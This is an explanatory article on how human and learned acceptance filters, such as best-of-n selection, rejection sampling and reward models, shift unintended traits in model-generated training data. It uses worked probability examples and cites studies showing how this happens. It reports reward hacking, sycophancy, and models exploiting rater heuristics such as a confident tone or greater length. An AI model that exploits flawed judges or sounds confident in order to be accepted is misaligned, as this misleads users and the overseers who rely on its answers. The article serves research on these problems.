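# What human acceptance filters select for in model-generated training data

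## What is a human acceptance filter, and where is one used?

Developers train many language and image models partly on outputs from earlier models, but they seldom use all of those outputs. A human acceptance filter is whoever or whatever selects the ones that go into the training set, either people who review the outputs or a program that has learned from people's choices. The next model imitates the accepted outputs, so it picks up the qualities people were looking for, along with any others that happened to make acceptance more likely.

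*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A user of Midjourney, a service that turns written descriptions into pictures, enters the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom", gets four images, and asks for an enlarged version of one. Only enlarged images enter JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney pictures and their prompts, so that one goes in and the other three do not. Anyone who later trains a model on JourneyDB trains it partly on this user's taste. The user need not have known this, and may have picked the image because it was the funniest or because it was the only one that showed the butterfly's wings correctly.

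In the example, Midjourney's model is the generator, the model that produces the outputs. Each of the four images is a candidate. The user is the acceptance filter, and the images users chose to enlarge are the accepted set. A trait is any measurable property of an output, such as its length or correctness. The trait shift is the trait's average in the accepted set minus its average among all candidates. If candidate answers average 200 words and accepted answers average 240, the trait shift in length is 40 words, even if nobody was selecting for length.

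### From a choice to a changed model

A language model works by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its first and largest round of training runs over a vast body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same exercise on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers attached. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, writes the quantity that training tries to make small as

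$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_M(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi_M$ is the probability that the model $M$ gives to that token. Training therefore raises the probability of each token in the answer. The formula has no place for the reason the answer got in. A correct figure in the third sentence and a cheerful "Great question!" at the start enter the sum in the same way.

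Paying people to write good answers is slow, and having them pick the best of several is much easier. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released chat models, describes how the team compared human-written answers with the model's on 180 examples. The model's answers were often competitive, which surprised the team and suggested that annotators' time would be better spent choosing answers than writing them.

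When an annotator chooses between two answers to one prompt, the record of that choice is a preference pair. Enough pairs make it possible to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the chosen answer tends to score above the rejected one, by making this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

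OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) made this arrangement widely known. Labellers wrote model answers and ranked outputs, OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the generator to produce outputs with higher scores. OpenAI acknowledged that the preferences were those of its labellers and the researchers who instructed them. It also tested labellers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred the new models about as often as the original labellers did. This suggests that the models hadn't merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, though both groups came from the same two contractors.

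A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose choices it was trained on. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2, and its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of new helpfulness comparisons. Agreement was 80.7% where annotators had rated one answer significantly better, and 54.7%, close to chance, where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Annotators also agree less with one another on these close pairs, so the reward model is not the only source of disagreement. Still, a finding about what people choose may not hold for a reward model trained on their choices, and a further experiment is needed to show that a generator changed as a result.

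### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest way to turn a filter's choices into a changed generator is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Patel sets it out in five steps, and Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, gives much the same procedure with a reward model as the filter. In general form it runs:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Have the current generator produce $n$ candidates for each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
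3. Have the filter score, rank or judge the candidates.
4. Keep the candidates that pass and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the generator on the accepted set, exactly as if people had written it.
6. If another round is wanted, go back to step 2 with the new generator.

The filter in step 3 need not involve people. *B-STaR* (2024), a paper on models that learn from their own reasoning, uses the same name for a procedure that keeps sampled solutions that reach the correct answer. Evidence about such filters does not transfer directly to human ones, because tone may affect whether a person accepts an answer but not whether a sum is correct.

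The name comes from statistics, where the method has a guarantee that the language-model version lacks. Patel traces the idea to John von Neumann in 1951. Suppose one wants samples from a distribution with a known density $p(x)$ but can only draw from a simpler one, $q(x)$. One finds a constant $M$ large enough that $p(x) \le M q(x)$ everywhere, draws $x$ from $q$, and accepts it with probability

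$$\frac{p(x)}{M\,q(x)}.$$

The accepted draws then follow $p$ exactly. The rejections do no harm, because the acceptance probability corrects for the difference between the two distributions.

For language models, nobody can write down the target density $p$. Lambert describes the target as high-quality completions, which is a goal but doesn't define a density. The filter's decision replaces the acceptance ratio, so the generator and filter together determine the distribution of the accepted set, and there is no target distribution to check it against.

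### The forms a filter takes

The simplest human acceptance filter is a yes-or-no decision on one candidate at a time. *IKS-Instruct* (2026), a dataset for teaching language models about Indian knowledge systems, uses one for doubtful cases. A small model scores how faithfully each generated example demonstrates a technique, and examples with middling scores enter the dataset only if a human annotator confirms them. The filtering as a whole removed about 15% of the examples. The rejection rate was highest in Vedic mathematics, where 67% of the machine-written demonstrations contained errors, and lowest, at 8%, among examples based on classical texts. Removing faulty examples therefore also changed the dataset's mix of subjects.

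With a rating threshold, raters grade each sample, and only samples that reach a set grade are kept. The clearest documented case with people as the filter is OpenAI's early instruction-following models. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's description of text-davinci-002, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The labellers' ratings selected these samples directly, without a reward model. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use reward models and reinforcement learning, and people often assume the same of text-davinci-002. A single overall grade doesn't record why a labeller marked a sample down. A sample that lost one point for a factual error and a sample that lost one point for a stiff tone would both have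 been rated 6 and excluded.

Best-of-n means generating $n$ candidates for a prompt and keeping the one judged best. It changes a model only when developers train on the chosen candidates, rather than just showing them to users. It also keeps a candidate even when all of them are poor. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

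Meta used best-of-n with a reward model for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. For Llama 2, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one as the "new gold standard". Up to the fourth version, this was the only way it trained on the reward model's scores. The team sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on its accepted answers, so the same filter selected answers for every model size. The third version, which trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team noticed this by reading outputs and reported that bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed it, but published no figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports typically 10 to 30 candidates per prompt over six rounds, with the reward model again picking the best.

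A filter can compare candidates within each prompt or hold them all to one standard. A common standard selects prompts as well as answers, and the prompts it drops are likely to be the hard ones. Lambert works through a toy case of five prompts with four scored answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt keeps all five prompts, but taking the five best answers overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Meta had this problem with Llama 3's coding data. Earlier versions of the model gave each answer a point for correctness and a point for style, and the team kept only answers with both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had disproportionately removed examples with challenging prompts. The team then revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

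Products collect choices too, usually through a thumbs-up button or by showing two answers side by side. Lambert notes that some companies use the results only to compare models, but reports that companies do fine-tune image generators on records of which pictures people selected.

Midjourney users' choices have also been used outside the company. For *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded 4,692,751 publicly available images from Midjourney's channel on the chat platform Discord, where users type prompts and select a preferred image for enlargement. They wanted to train and test models that interpret generated pictures, not to retrain Midjourney. Their dataset is therefore good evidence that casual choices end up in training data, but weaker evidence of a generator being trained on its own output. *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated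 Images* (2024) describes enlargement as optional, so the click is not a strict best-of-four choice, since a user who disliked all four images could select none. Users also click on first impression, before anyone has had to rely on the output.

### Filters in recent model reports

Reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe learned judges assessing individual answers, with people involved less directly. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from the company Liquid AI, comes closest to combining human and model judgment. People examine a subset of each candidate dataset to decide whether the dataset is eligible. A group of language models then scores the answers for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and fixed rules remove overused phrases and clichés. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the Korean company Naver, a judge model scores examples outside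 the reasoning data for helpfulness and safety, and the team drops those with low scores. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's team samples several candidates for each request and has a trained judge compare every pair. The judge's checklist includes conversational style alongside factual accuracy and usefulness, so this filter rewards style by design.

Stricter filtering does not always produce a better model. *IKS-Instruct* compares models trained on three successive versions of its data. The most aggressively curated version, with 7,130 pairs, produced the lowest-scoring model, and a version with 13,882 pairs produced the highest-scoring one. Because the stricter version was also about half the size, it is unclear whether the curation choices or the smaller amount of data lowered the score.

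In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) report that the published training procedures for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 include iterative rejection sampling and best-of-n. They object that developers often assume this general kind of training is harmless. In their experiments, they took 108 models with deliberately planted faults and trained them further with methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself, with no person choosing among the outputs. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score highly) generally decreased, but sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) increased. Africa and Mani attribute much of the effect to training on model-written answers, with or without selection, which is a good reason to study the generator and the filter separately.

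### Why the selection is silent

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the accepted set. Patel lists this as a weakness of the method, because if a generator keeps making the same mistake in answers that the filter discards, nothing in training penalises the mistake. Ferbach and colleagues make a similar point about retraining on images that users have picked, where the new model is trained without the rejected samples or access to the preferences that sorted them. A researcher who has only the finished dataset lacks the same information. They can easily compute the average length of the accepted answers, but they can't measure a trait shift without the rejected ones.

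Preference pairs are better in this respect because they keep the rejected answer. They still seldom include a reason for the choice, and developers discard some pairs before training. The Llama 3 team asked annotators how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, then left out of training the pairs whose two answers were rated as close.

Outsiders can see even less. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI companies disclose, scores OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquires its data. OpenAI's published account of its o3 and o4-mini models mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", a phrase that doesn't specify what anyone accepted or rejected.

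Researchers sometimes discover what a filter selects for by luck or through a well-chosen comparison. In early work on GPT-2, OpenAI trained summarising models on 60,000 four-way human comparisons and had labellers compare the results with a simple baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. The labellers preferred the baseline. OpenAI concluded that they were relying on simple heuristics and that its models were probably exploiting this. This would have been hard to tell from the accepted summaries alone.

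In the early rounds of work on Llama 3, Meta's team found that its training data, most of it model-generated, was full of emojis and exclamation points. The team wrote rules to remove or rebalance these, and to cut back on stock apologies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not establish whether the generator produced these habits on its own or the reward model selected for them, and the accepted answers look the same in either case.

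## How does choosing among outputs change traits that nobody chose?

We can use basic probability theory to separate the generator's contribution to a trait, such as Llama 3's emojis, from the filter's. We can also calculate how much a filter shifts any trait, including traits that the people running the filter never thought about.

### From candidates to the accepted set

Write $x$ for a candidate together with the prompt it answers. The generator produces $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the filter accepts it with probability $a(x)$. A perfectly consistent reviewer would give every candidate an $a(x)$ of either 0 or 1. Real reviewers disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so many values lie in between. Averaging $a(x)$ over everything the generator produces gives the overall acceptance rate, $E[a]$, and the accepted set follows the distribution

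$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{E[a]}.$$

If a filter accepts 10% of all candidates but 20% of those written as bullet points, bulleted answers will be twice as common in the accepted set as among the candidates. Filtering can't add a kind of answer that the generator never writes, even if the reviewers would have liked it.

This reweighting has the same form as an objective in reinforcement learning, as Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, explain. Of all possible distributions, $q$ is the one that makes

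$$E_q[\log a(x)]-D(q\,\|\,p)$$

as large as possible. Here $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ over accepted candidates, which measures how far the accepted set has moved from the generator. So a filter has an implied reward, the logarithm of the acceptance chance, even if nobody wrote one down. For a model that generates molecules, Anil and colleagues propose accepting only stable molecules and keeping one copy of each structure. Removing duplicates sounds like housekeeping, but in the formula it acts as a reward for unusual structures.

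### The trait shift

Let $T(x)$ be the value of some trait, such as length in words. Its average in the accepted set is $E[aT]/E[a]$. Subtracting its average among all candidates gives the trait shift:

$$E_q[T]-E_p[T]=\frac{E[aT]-E[a]\,E[T]}{E[a]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,T)}{E[a]}.$$

The covariance is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to be accepted more often. Filtering changes the trait's average only if the trait varies among the candidates and correlates with acceptance. If every candidate opens with "Great question!", every accepted answer will too. If half of them do and reviewers accept both halves equally often, the share among accepted answers is still half.

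Filtering shifts a trait that correlates with acceptance, whatever the reason for the correlation. Suppose half the candidates are right, and the generator sounds confident in 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A filter that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one will raise the share of confident answers from 50% to 60%. A reviewer who can't judge correctness but likes a confident tone could produce the same rise, so the average alone isn't enough to distinguish the two filters.

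Stricter filters can turn weak correlations into large shifts. Measured in standard deviations of the trait, the shift equals

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-E[a]}{E[a]}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the trait and the yes-or-no decision. The square root is 1 for a filter that accepts half of the candidates and 3 for one that accepts a tenth. A correlation of 0.1, which few people would notice while reviewing, then moves the trait by 0.3 standard deviations. The correlation may itself change as the filter gets stricter, so results from a lenient filter don't transfer automatically.

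### The same equation in biology

Evolutionary biologists have had this formula since about 1970. They owe it to George Price, a chemist on the Manhattan Project who later took up evolutionary theory in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in a population's average trait from parents to offspring as

$$\Delta E[T]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,T)+E[w\,\Delta T],$$

where $w$ is a parent's fitness relative to the average and $\Delta T$ is the difference between a parent and its offspring. Putting $a(x)/E[a]$ in place of $w$ turns the covariance into the trait shift. Biologists call this term the selection differential, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* notes.

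The other term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers imperfect copying. In model training, it is the gap between the accepted answers and what the retrained generator writes. A short training run might reproduce only part of a 40-word trait shift, and a long one might overshoot. Measuring the accepted answers therefore shows how the filter changed the data, but finding out how that data changed the model requires measuring the new generator's outputs. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives common machine-learning algorithms from the same equation, treating a model's parameters as the traits.

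Gardner defends Price's equation as a general definition of selection, while accepting that it predicts nothing by itself. Critics call the equation empty and, Gardner reports, compare it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. The trait-shift formula also predicts nothing by itself. Nobody can learn from the formula alone that reviewers like long answers, but it shows what to measure to find out.

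The biological version also helps with a problem in reading trait shifts. Biologists split the covariance into a part that arises between groups and a part that arises within them. For a filter, the natural groups are prompts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,T)=E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(a,T\mid\text{prompt})\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[a\mid\text{prompt}],\,E[T\mid\text{prompt}]\big).$$

Suppose answers to an easy prompt average 100 words and pass the filter 80% of the time, while answers to a hard prompt average 300 words and pass 20% of the time. If the filter ignores length within each prompt and both prompts have the same number of candidates, the average length falls from 200 words before filtering to 140 after. The drop comes entirely from the hard prompt losing more of its answers. The next model therefore trains on a smaller share of answers to the hard prompt, but the filter doesn't train it to answer either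 prompt more briefly. Someone who saw only the overall averages might conclude that the filter favours short answers. Best-of-n avoids this change in the mix of prompts because it keeps one answer per prompt.

### A worked example with four kinds of answer

Suppose half of a generator's answers are right, half are confident, and the two traits are independent. Each combination then makes up a quarter of the candidates. The acceptance chances here are invented for illustration.

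| Kind of answer | Share of candidates | Chance of acceptance | Share of accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 25% | 0.8 | 42% |
| Right, hedged | 25% | 0.6 | 32% |
| Wrong, confident | 25% | 0.4 | 21% |
| Wrong, hedged | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |

The overall acceptance rate is the average of the four chances, 0.475. Answers that are both right and confident therefore make up $0.25\times0.8/0.475$, or 42%, of the accepted set, and the other shares are calculated the same way. Of the accepted answers, 74% are right and 63% are confident.

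The covariance formula gives the same result when confidence is scored as 1 and hedging as 0. Then $E[aT]=0.25\times(0.8+0.4)=0.3$, and $E[a]\,E[T]=0.475\times0.5=0.2375$. The covariance is the difference, 0.0625. Dividing it by 0.475 gives a trait shift of 0.13, which raises the share of confident outputs from 50% to 63%.

So far the filter looks fairly good. It has raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, though it has also made the tone somewhat more confident. But it has also linked the two traits, so that confident answers are now more likely to be wrong than hedged ones. Among the candidates, both kinds were wrong half the time. In the accepted set, confident answers are wrong 33% of the time ($0.4/1.2$) and hedged answers 14% of the time ($0.1/0.7$). Both kinds have become more reliable, but hedged answers have improved much more.

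Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, which may be gallbladder disease. Among inpatients, the two conditions can therefore appear negatively related even if they are unrelated in the general population. In the example, a right answer is likely to be accepted in either tone, and a confident tone raises its chance by only a third. Confidence quadruples a wrong answer's chance of acceptance, from 0.1 to 0.4, so four out of five accepted wrong answers are confident.

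A filter that favours two traits doesn't always link them. They stay uncorrelated if confidence multiplies the chance of acceptance by the same factor for right and wrong answers. Here that would require a chance of 0.3 for wrong, hedged answers, because $0.8\times0.3=0.6\times0.4$. A third of accepted answers would then be wrong, whether confident or hedged, although 57% of the accepted set would still be confident. Above 0.3, the correlation reverses, and accepted answers that are confident are more likely to be right than hedged ones. To know which case applies, an auditor needs the acceptance rate for each combination of traits, not just separate rates for "right" and "confident".

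### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n looks different from a yes-or-no filter, because a candidate's fate depends on its rivals, but the same formula covers it. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the generator's answers to the same prompt that score below $x$, and suppose there are no ties. A candidate wins if all $n-1$ rivals score lower, so its acceptance chance is $F(x)^{n-1}$. One candidate in $n$ wins, so the acceptance rate is $1/n$ and

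$$q(x)=n\,F(x)^{n-1}\,p(x).$$

The divergence from the generator is the winners' average of $\log n+(n-1)\log F(x)$. Among winners, $\log F(x)$ averages $-1/n$, and so

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this expression is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as always exact. It is exact when scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen. A language model has a finite number of possible answers and can give the same one more than once, which makes the true divergence smaller. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is negligible for a few dozen long, open-ended answers.

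For short factual answers, the error can be large, because when most candidates are the same there is little to choose between. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better one every time, which gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. They found a similar gap with a real model on "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates.

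The same paper compares best-of-n with a filter that keeps drawing until a candidate passes a fixed score. If a fraction $w$ of candidates pass, the divergence is $\log(1/w)$. A threshold that one in sixteen candidates pass therefore has a divergence of 2.77, while best-of-16, which needs the same number of draws on average, has at most 1.84. By the filter's score, the accepted answer beats a fresh answer from the generator about 97% of the time with the threshold and at most 94% of the time with best-of-16. The threshold therefore does better on the filter's score, but moves the model further from where it started.

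Divergence measures how far the answers have moved without identifying which traits moved. To find that, suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the trait rises or falls with the score along a straight line, plus unrelated variation. Best-of-n looks only at the score, so the trait moves by its correlation with the score, $\rho$, times the expected top score:

$$\frac{\text{trait shift}}{\sigma_T}=\rho\,m_n,$$

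where $\sigma_T$ is the trait's standard deviation and $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates ($n$) | Divergence, at most | Expected top score, in standard deviations | Shift in a trait correlated 0.3 with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.70 |
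| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

If a filter keeps the highest-scoring of 16 candidates, a trait that correlates 0.3 with the score shifts by about 0.53 standard deviations on average. If that trait is length, and answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the selected answers will be about 32 words longer. The shift grows more slowly as candidates are added, so going from 16 to 1,000 doesn't quite double it.

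Under these assumptions, drawing more candidates also doesn't change how far a wanted trait moves relative to an unwanted one. If correctness correlated with the score at 0.6 and length at 0.3, correctness would move twice as far as length at every $n$. Changing that ratio would require changing the score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method of selection with a divergence of $K$ can raise the average reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same argument applies to a normally distributed trait. For best-of-16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the average score rises by 1.77. Best-of-n therefore uses nearly all of its divergence to raise the score, and traits that correlate with the score move with it.

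### Why training copies the incidental traits too

Fine-tuning on the accepted set brings the new generator's distribution, $\pi$, closer to $q$. The average training loss splits into two parts:

$$-E_q[\log\pi(x)]=H(q)+D(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

$H(q)$ depends only on the accepted set, so training can reduce only the divergence between the accepted set and the new model. That divergence reaches zero when the two match exactly. In the four-cell example, a developer might want a model that is right 74% of the time but confident only half the time. That model would have a higher loss than an equally accurate one that was confident 63% of the time, so further training would make it confident more often. A model that matched the accepted set exactly would also learn the correlation between confidence and error, so its confident answers would be wrong more often than its other answers.

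If the accepted answers come from a model other than the one being trained, training copies that model's habits as well. Llama 2's smaller models, for example, learned from answers written by the largest one. The accepted answers then differ from the smaller model's own by the difference between the two models plus the trait shift from the filter. If the large model's answers are on average 30 words longer than the small one's, and filtering raises that average by another 20, the small model trains on answers 50 words longer than its own.

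Rejected answers add information that imitation lacks. The best-known way to use them without a separate reward model is direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs. For a chosen answer $x_c$ and a rejected answer $x_r$ to the same prompt, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_c)}{p(x_c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_r)}{p(x_r)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's training formula, $p$ is the model before training and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

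Any opening that the two answers share cancels out. If both begin with "Great question!", those words add the same amount to each side of the subtraction, so training doesn't push the model to use them more or less often. This removes much of the large model's influence in the Llama 2 case, since both answers in a pair would have the large model's habits. But the model can still learn traits that correlate with being chosen, such as length if the chosen answers are usually longer than the rejected ones.

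Using rejected answers also lets training push a trait further than imitation would. In the example, wrong, hedged answers fall from 25% to 5% in the accepted set, and a perfect imitator of that set would still produce them 5% of the time. Training on pairs has no such target. If one kind of answer is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as the model favors it more strongly, and the limit depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$ and of when to stop. Training on pairs can therefore remove mistakes that imitation would preserve, but it can also exaggerate an incidental trait beyond its level in the chosen answers.

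### When the judge makes mistakes

The discussion so far has taken the score as given. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that earlier analyses of best-of-n didn't guarantee good results when the reward model differs from the true reward.

The judge's error can be treated as one more trait. Suppose the score is true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a candidate scoring $s$ has an expected quality of

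$$E[X]+\big(s-E[X]-E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and the judge's error vary equally, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate comes from quality and half from error. Drawing more candidates increases both halves, so the judge increasingly overrates the winner, but the winner's true quality also keeps improving.

Experiments have found something worse, which is that quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues couldn't afford enough human judgments to measure this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then used these to pick answers. True quality followed

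$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D(q\,\|\,p)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $d=\alpha/\beta$ selection is worse than taking an answer at random. The team settled on this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked that it held up to $n=60{,}000$. Because independent normal errors can't produce a fall, they concluded that the errors must behave differently or that something else was going wrong too.

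One possibility is that the judge is least reliable about the answers it rates highest. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a judge with this fault. It ranked most answers correctly but the very top ones in reverse, and quality rose and then fell as $n$ grew. A small fault is enough because picking the highest score makes a misleading score more likely to win. If only the top 5% of the judge's scores are misleading, a single draw has a 5% chance of landing there, but the highest-scoring of 16 draws has a 56% chance and the highest-scoring of 50 has a 92% chance. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

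They also present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ increases. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. Suppose an answer is good only if its score lies between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 90th and 95th. The chance that the winner is good is then $0.5^n-0.3^n+0.95^n-0.9^n$. It rises slightly from 0.250 to 0.253 at $n=2$, falls to 0.212 at $n=5$, climbs to 0.259 at $n=13$ and falls from then on. The theorem does hold if quality, plotted against the judge's score, changes direction at most once. A developer who sees quality dip after a few candidates shouldn't assume that it will keep falling.

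When tasks have checkable answers, researchers can measure accuracy without using a model as a substitute for the truth. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer reasoning questions and used a reward model to pick from up to 512 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. On the BigBench-Hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network to detect answers unlike those the generator usually gives, and subtracted a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward model's score. This kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 attempts. On BigBench-Hard with the same number of attempts, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, at 22.1%.

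Training on rejected answers doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 judging quality. As training moved the models further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell, much as it does under reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length wasn't the only feature the models were exploiting.

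More human judgments help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues extend their limit to a judge that has learned from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\phi M)\}},$$

where $\phi$ is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further selection can't raise the limit. Even if every response suited every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about a fifth. They tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

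All the judges in these best-of-n experiments are programs, and the studies mostly measure the chosen answers without retraining a generator on them. A generator that imitated those answers perfectly would match their average quality, so the decline should carry over to training. It is less clear whether the decline starts at the values of $n$ that developers use. Llama 3's reward model chose among 10 to 30 candidates and Midjourney's users choose among four, far fewer than 512. People also make errors, but none of these experiments measures how human errors grow with the number of options.

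Even with a moderate number of candidates, average quality can rise while bad acceptances also increase. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) had a small model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to determine which continuations were truly acceptable. Over 1,000 prompts, going from one candidate to 32 improved the average quality of the winners, but it also raised the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model rated as good from 104 to 210. When good answers to a prompt are rare, each extra candidate is mostly another chance to find a bad one that the reward model overrates. Rho and Lee trained their reward model on simulated choices that included the option of rejecting every candidate, and raised the passing score as the number of candidates grew. Bad acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466 on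 a scale from −1 to 1.

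## Do people accept confident answers more often, even wrong ones?

The four-cell example assumed that a confident tone helps wrong answers more than right ones. In practice, this depends on three easily confused claims: that people prefer confident text, that reward models trained on people's choices score it higher, and that generators trained on accepted answers become overconfident. There is good evidence that people rate answers lower for hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps", but much less evidence that they like emphatic certainty. Experiments clearly show that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. The evidence that generators become overconfident is moderate when they are trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and weak when they only imitate answers that people accepted.

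### What reviewers miss in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran one of the first direct tests in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the style with instructions that the raters never saw. They told the models to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain as if they didn't know the topic, to use complex language, or to use simple language. For a baseline, they added no instruction.

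This produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers rated their overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Leaving out answers that refused the request, the shares marked as factually wrong were:

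| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as cautious ones. The crowdworkers marked them wrong less than a third as often, although their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language, by contrast, had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

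The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The 300 examples were spread over five styles, or about 60 per style, so 24.6% represents only about 14 wrong answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why fewer of them were wrong. But that doesn't explain why the researchers found more errors in assertive answers than in answers written without a style instruction, while the crowdworkers found fewer.

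Missing an error is also different from accepting an answer. The main result on acceptance is a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which one causes the other. People may rate answers highly because they sound assertive, or find good answers more assertive. The question's wording probably raised the correlation too, because people had to rate how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive.

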